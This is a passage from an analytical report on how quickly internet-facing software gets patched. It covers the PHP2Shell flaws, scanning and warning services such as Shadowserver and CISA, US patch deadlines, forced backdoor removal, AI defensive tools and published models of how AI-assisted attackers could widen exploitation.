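PHP's developers released patches for the four branches they still supported, 8.2 to 8.5, but not for 8.1 or older. OffSeq lists backports for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, which someone has to compile from source code before installing, and none for 5.4 to 7.3. Linux distributors may also patch old versions that PHP's developers no longer support, as Ubuntu did for an old version of OpenSSL.

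Unsupported versions of PHP are very common. Arakas and colleagues found one on 61% of the hosts where they detected PHP. Censys found outdated PHP on over 70% of the WordPress installations it could reach, and only 14% of WordPress sites had the latest WordPress update. Many small businesses use WordPress without ever hiring a developer, so they may have nobody to upgrade PHP or check that the site still works.

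Because so many servers are unsupported, the speed of ordinary patching has surprisingly little effect on the half-life. Suppose that 61% of vulnerable services have no official fix, and that owners replace them as slowly as they replace unsupported Nginx servers, whose number would take about 1,750 days to halve. The table compares two patching speeds for the other 39%.

| Half-life on supported versions | Vulnerable after 30 days | Vulnerable after 180 days | Time until half are fixed |
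|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 80% | 57% | about 500 days |
| 2 days | 60% | 57% | about 500 days |

Even if every owner with a supported version patched on the first day, more than half of the services would still be vulnerable six months later.

If backports reached half of the unsupported services as quickly as the official patches reached the supported ones, with a 30-day half-life, half of all services would be fixed in about 54 days instead of about 500. The example probably overstates the problem, because some of the unsupported 61% already get fixes from a distributor. It also counts every service equally, whether it is a forgotten test page or a busy shop.

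### Fifty thousand attempts

In the first 48 hours, OffSeq recorded attempts from nine addresses to exploit the flaws. By the morning of 26 October, honeypots and other sensors run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The busiest hour so far had been that morning. About 170 of the addresses had gone beyond probing and were sending code for the server to run.

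Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reported millions of attempts as early as 22 October. Such totals depend heavily on how much of the internet the observer can see, and they are weak evidence of how many attempts succeeded. Also on 22 October, Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reported large-scale evidence of exploitation. On 26 October, SC Media UK still knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation.

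| Observer | Position in late October |
|---|---|
| Sophos | PHP2Shell had not become a mass exploitation event |
| watchTowr | No reliable, indiscriminate exploitation |
| Wiz | Few attempts in its own data, and no public exploit that worked on any target |
| Unit 42 | Withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency |
| Adel Karimi, Perplexity | 35 successful attacks on a honeypot |

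Most honeypots could not have shown whether the attacks worked. OffSeq's decoys only imitate a server, so no attack on them can succeed. Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, ran a real, unpatched copy of PHP and could link each attack to the program it started on the server. Karimi acknowledged deliberately choosing a setup that made the attack easier, so the result proves that attackers had exploits that could work but doesn't show how often they would work elsewhere.

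### The break-ins that came to light

Reports of victims soon followed. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls after using PHP2Shell against targets in four countries. Dream Research, whose findings Tsai quotes, had found traces on 25 October of a campaign that took full control of 25 servers, some of them in a network affiliated with the US government. The campaign appeared to be Chinese and AI-assisted. These are probably two accounts of the same campaign, with slightly different totals. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in the operating system.

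Researchers had already found a successful attack when SC Media UK wrote on 26 October that nobody had publicly reported one. A week without confirmed victims is weak evidence that there are none, particularly when attackers choose a few targets and try to stay hidden.

PHP also runs inside products, such as these firewalls, whose owners may never have heard of it. A later OffSeq summary lists Palo Alto Networks devices among the confirmed victims, and these may be the same firewalls. As with the embedded devices that had Heartbleed, the owner has to wait for the manufacturer's update. A firewall is also more valuable to an attacker than a typical small website, because it sits between the internet and an organisation's internal network.

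Known break-ins are few compared with the number of exposed systems. If only a million services were vulnerable, 25 break-ins would be one in 40,000. Even if PHP2Shell had a hundred times as many victims as researchers have found, the share would be one in 400, compared with about 44% in the PaperCut campaign.

"AI-assisted" could mean anything from the attackers using a model to write a few scripts to agents carrying out most of the intrusion, as in the PaperCut campaign. The small number of victims is compatible with either.

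### Why there were so few

Whittaker gives secrecy much of the credit, because it let large hosting companies prepare updates before most attackers knew about the flaws. Secrecy probably prevented many break-ins in the first days, but it can't explain the weeks that followed, when the flaws were public and much of the internet was still unpatched. The emergency shutdowns can't explain those weeks either, since they protected particular sites for a day or so.

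The difficulty of the attack better explains those weeks. According to a summary that Tsai quotes, the computer scientist Steve Bagley has explained that PHP2Shell works well on a quiet test machine but much less well on a busy server, where other visitors' requests interfere. Consistent with this, Karimi's successful attacks were on a honeypot set up to make them easy, while the huge number of attempts elsewhere led to few known victims. By contrast, attackers needed little more than a server's address to exploit PaperCut's flaws.

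Reliable attacks probably do exist, although most attackers didn't have one in October. Calif describes two of its own exploits as reliable. Wiz's partners privately showed it exploits that worked on a variety of targets. The security company Trail of Bits has an unreleased exploit that its chief executive, Dan Guido, calls "production-grade" and says works on ordinary servers under load. Guido has a commercial interest in impressing people, but three separate groups report similar success.

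Jake Knott of watchTowr observed that, after nearly a week of "the entire industry throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", there was still no mass exploitation. This is also useful evidence about AI, because defenders and attackers could all run models on a famous flaw with published patches, yet a dependable exploit for ordinary servers did not become widely available within days. The task may have been too hard for the models, or the people who succeeded may have kept the result to themselves, as Trail of Bits did. A week is a short trial, and the public evidence can't show which explanation is correct.

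Attackers with a good exploit may also have preferred to use it sparingly, because a mass campaign quickly attracts attention and leads more owners to patch. A quiet campaign can still compromise a few valuable targets, such as firewalls in a government-linked network. If attackers held back, the low total partly reflects their choices and is weaker evidence of how many servers they could have reached.

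Of these explanations, only the difficulty of the attack and the attackers' restraint apply to servers that are still unpatched, and both could disappear. If someone published a reliable exploit for ordinary WordPress servers, attackers with little skill could use it on all of them. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, who followed the Delft counts, warned that such an exploit would make PHP2Shell "a much bigger mess". The servers with no official fix would be the easiest to find in large numbers, even months later.

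### Further flaws in October and November

Owners who patched on 21 October had more to do two days later, when PHP's developers warned of another flaw that could let an attacker run code on a server. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) explains that it affects only applications with an unusual configuration. The developers considered an attack unlikely, so they left the fix for the next routine release and advised owners to turn off one feature. OffSeq also lists a related flaw in Brotli, a compression format, that got a patch after the emergency release.

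Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that on 19 November the fix for the flaw announced in October had still not been released. By then, attackers had had nearly four weeks to study a published flaw with no patch. Waiting for a routine release spared owners a second emergency and gave the developers time to test the fix, which is reasonable if few servers have the unusual configuration.

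## Scanning by defenders: warnings, deadlines and automatic repair

Defenders who scan the internet for vulnerable systems can rarely repair the ones they find. Most warn the owner and scan again later to see whether the system was fixed. Governments can also set repair deadlines for their own agencies, and sometimes a software maker or the police fix a machine without waiting for its owner.

### From a scan to a warning

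Shadowserver has sent free warnings to network owners for over 20 years. *Collaborative Response to Emerging Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Exposed Edge Devices* (Kijewski, 2025) describes how the service works. Every day Shadowserver contacts about 3.7 billion IPv4 addresses and 3.2 billion IPv6 addresses. It sorts the results by network and sends each subscriber a report on their registered addresses and domains. National response teams receive the results for their whole country, so they can warn owners who have never heard of Shadowserver. The next day's scan shows which systems are still vulnerable.

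When a serious new flaw appears, defenders need a test that detects it without exploiting it. They don't log in to systems, and they try not to change anything or collect sensitive data. Writing such a test takes hours or days. The test often can't detect a temporary protection, so some owners get warnings about systems that are already safe. Attackers don't have these limits, which may partly explain why Shadowserver counted 204 vulnerable PaperCut servers shortly before AI agents broke into 440.

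| Case | First public alert | Reports to owners |
|---|---|---|
| Citrix remote-access products, 2023 | 18 July (Citrix's bulletin) | 20 July |
| Palo Alto Networks firewalls, 2024 | 8 November | 10 November (exposed systems only) |
| Microsoft SharePoint, 2025 | 19 July | 20 July by hand, 21 July automatically |

In the firewall case, Shadowserver had no test for the flaw until 19 November, the day its honeypots first recorded attacks. Before then, it could tell owners only that their firewall's management page was open to the internet. Those reports were still useful, because owners could take the page off the internet without knowing whether the firewall had the flaw.

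The SharePoint warnings were largely a European effort. On 19 July the Dutch company Eye Security warned of mass break-ins, and the next day it and watchTowr asked Shadowserver to help reach the victims. Shadowserver immediately began contacting national response teams. On 21 July DIVD, a group of Dutch volunteers who find vulnerable systems and warn their owners, supplied data on more victims. Ten days later, work with Germany's CERT-Bund and the company Validin improved the scan, partly by allowing it to find servers that respond only to requests for a particular website name. For the victims already identified, the warnings came too late to prevent a break-in and could only limit the damage.

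Attackers can also hide from the scans. In October 2023 Shadowserver began looking for a backdoor (a hidden way back in) that attackers had left on Cisco network devices. The attackers changed the backdoor on 22 October and again on 3 November. Shadowserver updated its scan one day after the first change and two days after the second. A falling count during those days would have been weak evidence that devices were being repaired. Shadowserver was still finding the backdoor in September 2025.

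By July 2026, Shadowserver's reporting service supported more than 10,000 organisations, including 201 national response teams covering 175 countries and territories, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *The Shadowserver Alliance* (2026). But its coverage of individual networks in September 2025 ranged from 76% in North America and 69% in Europe to 41% in South America and 30% in Asia. A national team can fill these gaps only if it forwards the reports, and the Dutch team forwarded few of the report types that mentioned municipal addresses.

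Even a daily scanning cycle can be too slow. In June 2026 attackers were installing backdoors on Ivanti Sentry devices, which connect employees' phones to company systems, less than 48 hours after the patch came out. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Media Coverage* includes a report that its scans found only 19 vulnerable devices, few enough for staff to telephone every owner they could identify. But at least two of the devices already had a backdoor, so a call would have come too late to prevent those break-ins.

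### Warnings from CISA

CISA started a programme in 2023 to warn owners about flaws that ransomware gangs commonly use. CISA (2023) says it covers critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and energy companies. According to Campus Technology's *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (2023), regional staff contact the owner. They give the device's maker, model and address, and explain how CISA found the flaw and how to deal with it. The owner can check with CISA that the message is genuine, which matters because an unexpected email about a security problem looks a lot like a scam.

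CISA sent 1,754 of these warnings in 2023, and in 852 cases (49%) the owner patched the device, protected it in some other way or took it offline, according to Greig's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot*. Government bodies, including schools, received 641 of the warnings and healthcare organisations 440.

CISA had no unwarned group for comparison, so the 49% can't all be attributed to the warnings. In the Heartbleed experiment, 27% of the contacts who had not yet received a warning began patching within eight days. The owners CISA warned may have had months to act.

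CISA also scans the systems of organisations that sign up for its free Cyber Hygiene service. More than 7,600 had done so by April 2024. Its officials say participants typically reduce their "risk and exposure" by 40% in the first year. That figure comes from comparing organisations before and after they chose to join, so it probably overstates how much the service would help less interested owners. The scans had found over three million known vulnerabilities since 2022. CISA narrows such lists to the flaws attackers use, because a warning about all of them would be hard to act on.

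### Two experiments from 2016

Controlled experiments show more clearly how much a warning achieves. For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues warned thousands of contacts about three kinds of problem: industrial control systems open to the internet, servers whose firewalls seemed to ignore IPv6 traffic, and machines that attackers could use to flood others with data. They left some owners unwarned as a control group and varied who received the warning, how detailed it was and what language it was in.

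Emailing the network's registered contact directly, with the details in the email, worked best and led an additional 11% of contacts to act compared with the control group. Going through national response teams was less effective, and sending a second warning to the same people made no difference. Most contacts did nothing, and many of those who acted fixed only some of their systems.

The effect of 11 percentage points in the 2016 experiment is close to the 13-point gap after eight days in the Heartbleed experiment. This is a little surprising, since Heartbleed was front-page news and the problems in the 2016 experiment were obscure. Publicity may lead more owners to act, whether or not they are warned, without making a warning much more effective.

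Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, tested warnings for over 44,000 vulnerable websites. They assigned sites to a control group or to one of four channels: standard addresses such as "webmaster", the domain's registered contact, the hosting provider, or a trusted third party such as a response team. Each message linked to the full report, so the researchers could see whether anyone opened the report.

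| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Reports sent | 35,832 |
| Reports that reached someone who viewed them | 2,064 (5.8%) |
| Chance of a repair once the owner had read the report | About 40% |
| Sites still vulnerable after a month | 74.5% |

Multiplying the two rates gives about 23 repairs per 1,000 reports sent. About a quarter of the sites were fixed within the month, so most of these fixes must have had causes other than the reports. The researchers found that the warnings had a statistically significant but marginal effect.

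Most recipients in this experiment therefore failed to act because they never read the report. Registered addresses can be out of date, spam filters can block bulk email, and some people won't click on a stranger's link. Li and colleagues avoided the last problem by putting the details in the message. But a better message can't help when it goes to someone with no authority over the server, as often happened with the Dutch municipalities.

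Both experiments are ten years old, and AI tools could now help find the right contact or write a separate explanation for each owner. But scammers can use the same tools, so owners may start ignoring even well-written warnings. Repeating the 2016 experiments with current tools would show which effect is larger.

### Patch deadlines for US agencies

CISA has more power over federal civilian agencies than over other owners because it can issue directives those agencies must follow. A 2021 directive created its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and usually gave agencies two weeks to fix a recent flaw. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that they faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

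On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a directive, BOD 26-04, which combines and updates the 2021 rules and an earlier set for internet-facing systems. One reason CISA (2026) gives is that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Agencies had until 7 August to change their policies and must follow the new deadlines from 7 December.

The deadline depends on whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker can reliably automate the attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control of the system. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all 16 combinations of these factors, which reduce to five groups.

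| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| At least three of: exposed, listed, automatable, total control | 3 days |
| Listed, with at most one of the other three | 14 days |
| Not listed, but exposed and either automatable or giving total control | 14 days |
| Not listed, and either exposed only, or automatable on a system that is not exposed | 60 days |
| None of the four, or total control only | Next major upgrade |

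If the flaw is listed and gives total control, the agency must meet the three-day deadline and also check whether an attacker has already broken in, which an ordinary count of patched servers would not show. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance recommends saving evidence before patching and finishing a report within 72 hours of the listing.

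The new deadlines could have made a difference for the PaperCut flaws, which would have met all four conditions on an exposed server. A three-day deadline counted from PaperCut's advisory would have ended on 30 August, a day before the AI agents' first break-in. The deadlines CISA actually set were 11 and 14 September. But an agency could have met the three-day deadline by installing only the first emergency patch, which left the server vulnerable.

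*CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 October that CISA had given agencies until 29 October to address PHP2Shell. The deadline was eight days after the patch and 12 days after the first recorded exploitation attempt.

A deadline tied to CISA's list can start late, because attacks often begin weeks before a flaw is listed. The new rules partly solve this by giving exposed systems the three-day deadline even for an unlisted flaw, if an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control. But someone must first judge whether the flaw meets those conditions. Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA's ratings cover only 45.8% of catalogued flaws, which leaves agencies to rate the rest themselves. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells such ratings.

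AI could also shorten repair deadlines by making attacks easier to automate. A flaw that gives total control of an exposed system has a 14-day deadline while it is unlisted and hard to automate. If agents learn to carry out the attack reliably, the deadline falls to three days, perhaps for thousands of flaws at once. CISA found that about 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities needed the three-day repair and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 open vulnerabilities would have about 100 urgent repairs, or 500 if the share rose to 5%.

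### Can agencies and companies keep up?

Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA had chosen a deadline of three days instead of 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet it. They will have to do so after severe cuts to their budgets and staff. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and objects that the directive doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch. An agency can take a system with such a flaw offline, but the people who depend on it then lose the service.

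The new deadlines are only now taking effect, so there is no record yet of how well agencies meet them. The wider evidence is discouraging. According to a Verizon report cited by Tenable, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, organisations had fully fixed a smaller share of listed flaws in 2025 than the year before, when the share was 38%. They may have become slower, or they may have had more flaws to fix. The measure is also strict, since a flaw patched on 99 of an organisation's 100 servers doesn't count as fully fixed.

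Outside government, the directive most clearly affects cloud companies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, had planned to make its new rules on vulnerabilities compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. It moved the start to 7 December 2026 and will revoke the certification of any service that still doesn't comply after 7 March 2027. Companies that comply will probably also protect any other customers who use the same systems.

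FedRAMP also requires providers to assume that an attacker can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. Providers therefore do not have to wait for a rating, but they must treat more flaws as urgent. They can sometimes get more time to install a patch by blocking the attack or taking the system off the internet.

Other companies may become bound by the deadlines through their contracts, because CISA told agencies to review their agreements with contractors. Nextgov/FCW reported in October 2026 that the FBI had already removed an Accenture contractor after a missed patch led to a breach. Wiley Rein also warns that people may mistake the federal timetable for a standard that every organisation should meet. A small company with one administrator would struggle to meet it, although it could use the same questions to decide what to fix first.

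### Updates that install themselves

With automatic updates, the owner agrees once or accepts the maker's default setting, and the software then installs patches itself. An owner who never reads a warning can therefore still get the patch, though not necessarily quickly, as Nappa and colleagues found for Chrome.

The main safety objection to automatic updates is that a faulty one can break many machines at once. In July 2024 an automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Attackers may also break into a vendor's update system and use it to distribute their own code.

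Makers can reduce the first risk by releasing an update in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of those computers and waited for problems, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have had to wait, but that does more harm than good only when a delay of hours exposes many of them to attack. A patch for a flaw that attackers are already using should therefore get a shorter trial than a routine one.

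Servers are harder to update automatically than browsers because other software on them may depend on the old version. PaperCut's emergency patches broke some customers' logins, and automatic installation would have spread that problem faster. But it would also have installed the second and third patches for owners who thought the first had been enough.

### The removal of backdoors from Exchange servers

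A government can go further and change a machine without its owner's consent. In early 2021 attackers exploited four flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software before a patch existed, and left backdoors on many servers. Owners patched quickly after Microsoft released a fix on 2 March. Palo Alto Networks' *How Quickly Are We Patching Microsoft Exchange Servers?* (2021) counted 125,000 unpatched servers on 8 March and 80,000 on 11 March, a fall of 36% in three days. At that pace the number would halve in less than five days. But the patch didn't remove backdoors that attackers had already installed.

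In April a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove one group's backdoors from servers in the United States. The FBI sent a command through each backdoor to copy it as evidence and then delete it. According to the Justice Department's announcement of 13 April 2021, many owners had already removed the backdoors themselves, but hundreds remained. The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malicious software, so an attacker could have broken in again. It tried to notify the owners afterwards.

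The legal objection is that the police entered private computers without the knowledge or consent of their owners, who were victims, not suspects. Supporters can reply that a judge approved the search under a rule made for cases involving computers in many districts, and that the intruders would otherwise have kept their access. Warning the owners first would also have been difficult, because most of them had missed weeks of publicity.

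Another objection is safety, because deleting something on an unfamiliar server can interrupt service or destroy evidence the owner needs. The FBI reduced this risk by limiting the operation to known files and keeping copies. Installing patches would have been much riskier, because a patch changes the program itself and the FBI couldn't have tested it against every owner's setup. The Exchange operation is therefore a good precedent for removing a known backdoor but a weak one for forced patching.

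A national court also has limited jurisdiction. Of the 80,000 servers still unpatched on 11 March, only 20,000 were in the United States. Similar operations elsewhere need foreign courts or police, and an AI campaign like the one against PaperCut can reach dozens of countries in two days.

Authorities can sometimes cut off the attacker without changing the victim's machine. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Media Coverage* also describes an operation against Sality, a network of infected computers. The FBI, the security company CrowdStrike and others redirected the infected machines' connections away from the criminals. Shadowserver then worked with internet providers and national response teams to identify and warn the victims. Redirecting connections is less intrusive than the Exchange operation, but the infection remains until the owner removes it.

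### What AI tools have done for defenders

The best evidence of AI repairing software in real use comes from organisations that control their own code, such as the customers of Anthropic's tool. These organisations still had to deploy the repairs to any exposed servers running the code. There are few published measurements of AI agents installing patches on live servers.

There is a similar gap in the evidence on how well AI agents find forgotten systems, because the British government trials used simpler tools. A useful trial would compare an agent's list with one that staff had checked by hand, and count both the systems the agent found and its false matches.

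The main result from 2025 on automatically writing and testing patches comes from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems could test their patches automatically, but they didn't have to install them on a working server, persuade a customer to accept an interruption or deal with an old application that depended on the faulty code.

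| Use of AI | Evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing an organisation's own code | Over 2,100 flaws patched in three weeks | Real use |
| Writing and testing patches | 43 of 54 discovered flaws patched | Competition |
| Writing filtering rules | 22 families of exploits | Laboratory |
| Restarting compromised applications | Scripted attacks on a practice website | Laboratory |

Filtering rules need less cooperation from owners, because one rule can protect many devices. *REFN* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write rules for the gateways that connect homes and offices to the internet. The system collected information about known flaws and past fixes, then tested each proposed rule on a simulated network with both attacks and ordinary traffic. The model got a reward when the rule stopped the attack and a penalty when the rule blocked legitimate traffic or let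 the attack through.

Across 22 families of exploits, the system was 21.1% more accurate than the alternatives in the test. It took an average of 3.65 hours to provide protection, which Yu and colleagues contrast with 60 to 150 days for patching. Much of that difference arises because patching times include delays by owners who forget, wait for suppliers or refuse the interruption, while the system was tested in a laboratory without such owners. It would be fairer to compare the system with security companies that already write and distribute rules by hand.

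The approach also assumes that the gateway can recognise an attack inside encrypted traffic, either by decrypting it or from other clues, and that attackers can't break into the gateway. Both are serious assumptions, and attackers often target such devices. False alarms may also lead a website's owner to switch off a blocking rule. On a site with a million legitimate requests a day, a rule that wrongly blocks 0.1% of them causes 1,000 failures a day.

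Another approach is to remove attackers quickly after they break in. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2026) tested software from the Dutch research organisation TNO that restarts a web application from a clean copy when it detects signs of a break-in. The restart removes malicious programs that exist only in memory or temporary files. It doesn't fix the flaw the attacker used, so the attacker can return unless the clean copy includes a patch.

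The researchers attacked a deliberately vulnerable practice website to install a cryptocurrency miner. They wrote the attack scripts by hand and had not yet tested an AI attacker or set up the four server copies that would keep the site running during a restart. Their early results are encouraging for defense against repeated attacks of this type, but provide little evidence about defense against an agent that changes its methods.

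Restarting also works better against a mining program, which has to run for a long time to earn money, than against an intruder who can take passwords and leave. The software's checks run every 15 seconds by default, while one attacker broke into a PaperCut decoy in less than five seconds.

Gijsen and colleagues add that security staff have long hesitated to let software respond on its own, because they fear it will interrupt the services it is supposed to protect. Attackers have little reason to share this fear, since an agent's operator can move on to another server if an attack crashes the first. But if an automatic repair crashes a hospital's booking system, it causes the harm it was meant to prevent.

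### The same systems, but different powers

Attackers and defenders who scan the internet can get roughly the same list of exposed addresses. Their lists of vulnerable systems differ more, because attackers can use tests that responsible defenders won't. But owners can look inside their own machines and see backported fixes and settings that no outside scan detects.

Attackers and researchers differ more in what they can do after the scan. An attacker can use a working exploit without knowing who owns the server, but a researcher who used the same access to install a patch would break the law in most countries. The researcher therefore has to reach the owner first.

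The Heartbleed experiment gives a rough estimate of how many targets an attacker loses when defenders send warnings. One day after the first warnings, 79% of the warned contacts had not begun to patch, compared with 89% of the unwarned ones. The warning therefore left an attacker arriving that day with about 11% fewer unpatched contacts. By day eight the reduction was about 17%. The reduction in unpatched servers was probably smaller. These results suggest that warnings help less against an attacker who is ready the next day than against one who comes later.

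AI makes both attackers and defenders faster, but even when a warning arrives in a minute instead of a day, someone still has to read it. Defenders can gain as much from speed as attackers do only if they already have permission to act on many systems. A hosting company can patch its servers in bulk, a software maker can send out an automatic update, and a network such as Cloudflare's can block an attack for all its customers, though a forgotten server may have none of these protections.

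## Published estimates of what AI attackers could reach

Scans can show how many systems are vulnerable, but estimating how many of those systems AI attackers would break into also requires assumptions about the number of attackers, the work each victim takes, and how defenders respond.

### Organisations that attackers used to ignore

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that organisations that patch slowly have the most to lose. They contrast "leading-edge" organisations such as Google, which spend heavily on security, with "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. To show that the second group is large, they cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

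Many of these organisations have neglected security for years without suffering a serious attack. Murphy and Stone argue that attackers had plenty of targets but too little labour. A skilled person had to choose the victim, adapt the exploit and find a way through the network. Few people could do this, many of them could earn a good living legally, and those who chose to attack risked prison. AI could weaken all of these limits. Agents can do more of the work, less skilled people can direct them, and investigators may lose clues such as an attacker's working hours and reused code. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* likewise warns that defenders can no longer rely on attackers being scarce.

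Defenders can use AI too, but Murphy and Stone expect slow organisations to adopt it slowly. Their main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In March 2017 its staff patched a critical flaw within days of the announcement but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and had taken records on about 148 million Americans by the time the company noticed on 30 July. An AI inventory tool could have found the forgotten application, but auditors had already told Equifax to build an inventory and automate its patching, and the company had not done so.

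The survey is only indirect evidence of slow patching, since a business with no written policy may still get automatic updates. Murphy and Stone also acknowledge an exception to the labour argument, which is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. In 2017 the WannaCry worm infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers without anyone having to pick the victims, about two months after Microsoft released the patch.

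### Six steps to a ransom

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each, they calculate

expected yearly damage = groups of attackers × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success.

The formula has no term for the number of vulnerable victims, so it assumes that extra attackers can always find another target. Murray and colleagues quote British authorities who say that many devices do not get regular patches. The assumption is reasonable when there are few attackers, as in their model of ransomware attacks on small companies, where the most likely number of groups is ten, with a range of 1 to 40. It works less well for a product like PaperCut, where one campaign broke into a large share of all exposed servers.

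In the ransomware model, a group of about ten criminals breaks in through a flaw in an exposed web application or device. The attack succeeds only if every step does. The middle column below gives the model's success rate for each step without AI, assuming the earlier steps worked. Multiplying these rates gives a 3.3% chance that the whole attack succeeds. The last column shows how that chance would change if AI made one step certain to succeed.

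| Step | Chance of success without AI | Whole attack, if this step always worked |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 5.5% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 6.6% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 4.7% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 5.0% |
| Encrypting the victim's data | 80% | 4.1% |
| Getting paid | about 30% | 10.9% |

An AI that always got in would raise the number of successful attacks by two thirds. One that performed all five technical steps perfectly would raise it about ninefold, but only 30% of attacks would succeed, because the other 70% of victims would still refuse to pay.

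To estimate how AI changes the risk, Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts about the ransomware model. For the other eight models they used a language model to simulate experts, and they also tried it on the ransomware model for comparison. The simulated experts thought better exploits would help little against separated networks, offline backups and victims who refuse to pay. The human experts pointed out that most small companies lack strong defences of this kind, and their estimates of the added risk were sometimes more than ten times higher. The later steps of an attack do limit attackers, but the two groups disagreed about how much this protects a typical small company.

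With the AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine models. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates. The number of groups attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed, which fits Murphy and Stone's argument. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The estimates leave out new defences and predate Claude Mythos Preview by about six months.

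### When attackers multiply faster than patches arrive

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models unpatched flaws as a queue. Defenders discover flaws at random times and patch them one at a time in order of discovery. Meanwhile, each flaw attracts attackers, and those attackers attract others.

| Symbol | Rate | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| γ | New flaws appear | 0.8 |
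| δ | Defenders discover a given flaw | 0.25 |
| μ | Defenders patch flaws from the queue | 1 |
| λ₀ | Attackers arrive independently | 0.4 |
| λ | Each active attacker attracts another | 0.4 |
| θ | Each active attacker exploits the flaw, then leaves | 0.25 |

Because new flaws keep joining the queue, the effective patching rate is only μ − γ, or 0.2. The number of attackers on a flaw grows at the rate κ = λ − θ, or 0.15. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

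κ < δ and κ < μ − γ.

The average number of exploits per flaw is therefore finite only if the attackers' growth rate κ is lower than both the rate δ at which defenders discover flaws and the effective patching rate μ − γ. Let r be the smaller of δ and μ − γ. The chance that a flaw is still unpatched after a long time t shrinks roughly as e^(−rt), while the expected number of attackers grows as e^(κt). If κ is at least as large as r, the few flaws that stay unpatched longest are exploited so many times that the average is infinite, even though each flaw is exploited a finite number of times.

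With the starting values, a flaw gets an average of 34 exploits before it is patched. Cosandal and colleagues then double the rates that AI might speed up, λ and λ₀ for attackers and δ and μ for defenders, and the average becomes infinite. The last two rows of the next table show the results of their formula for further changes.

| Rates doubled | κ | δ | μ − γ | Expected exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
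| None | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| λ, λ₀, δ, μ | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Infinite |
| The same, plus θ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| All six | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

In the second row, patching is effectively six times as fast because the number of new flaws stays the same. But discovery only doubles, while attackers' growth more than triples because they attract one another faster and don't leave any sooner. Discovery becomes the bottleneck, and extra patching capacity can't make up for it.

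The result depends on which rates count as "both sides". If attackers also exploit flaws and move on twice as fast, the average falls to 6.6, because each attacker has less time to attract others. Doubling all six rates runs the same process at twice the speed. In the model, equal speed-ups can therefore make things worse, but whether they do depends on details nobody has measured. All the values are illustrative, and small changes to them can have large effects near the boundary. Raising λ alone by 10% takes the average from 34 to about 223.

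An infinite average is also impossible for any real product, because the number of exposed systems is limited. In a second version of the model by Cosandal and colleagues, attackers gradually lose interest and the average is always finite. In both versions, a single patch ends all attacks on a flaw, so no systems are left unpatched. This describes one organisation with one repair queue better than it describes the whole internet.

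### How much would instant exploits add?

If AI made exploits instant, they would find at most 16% more open systems for a typical flaw. If a share S of the vulnerable systems is still open when an exploit appears, an instant exploit would find 1/S times as many. The median share in Nappa and colleagues' study of desktop programs was 86%, which gives 1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16.

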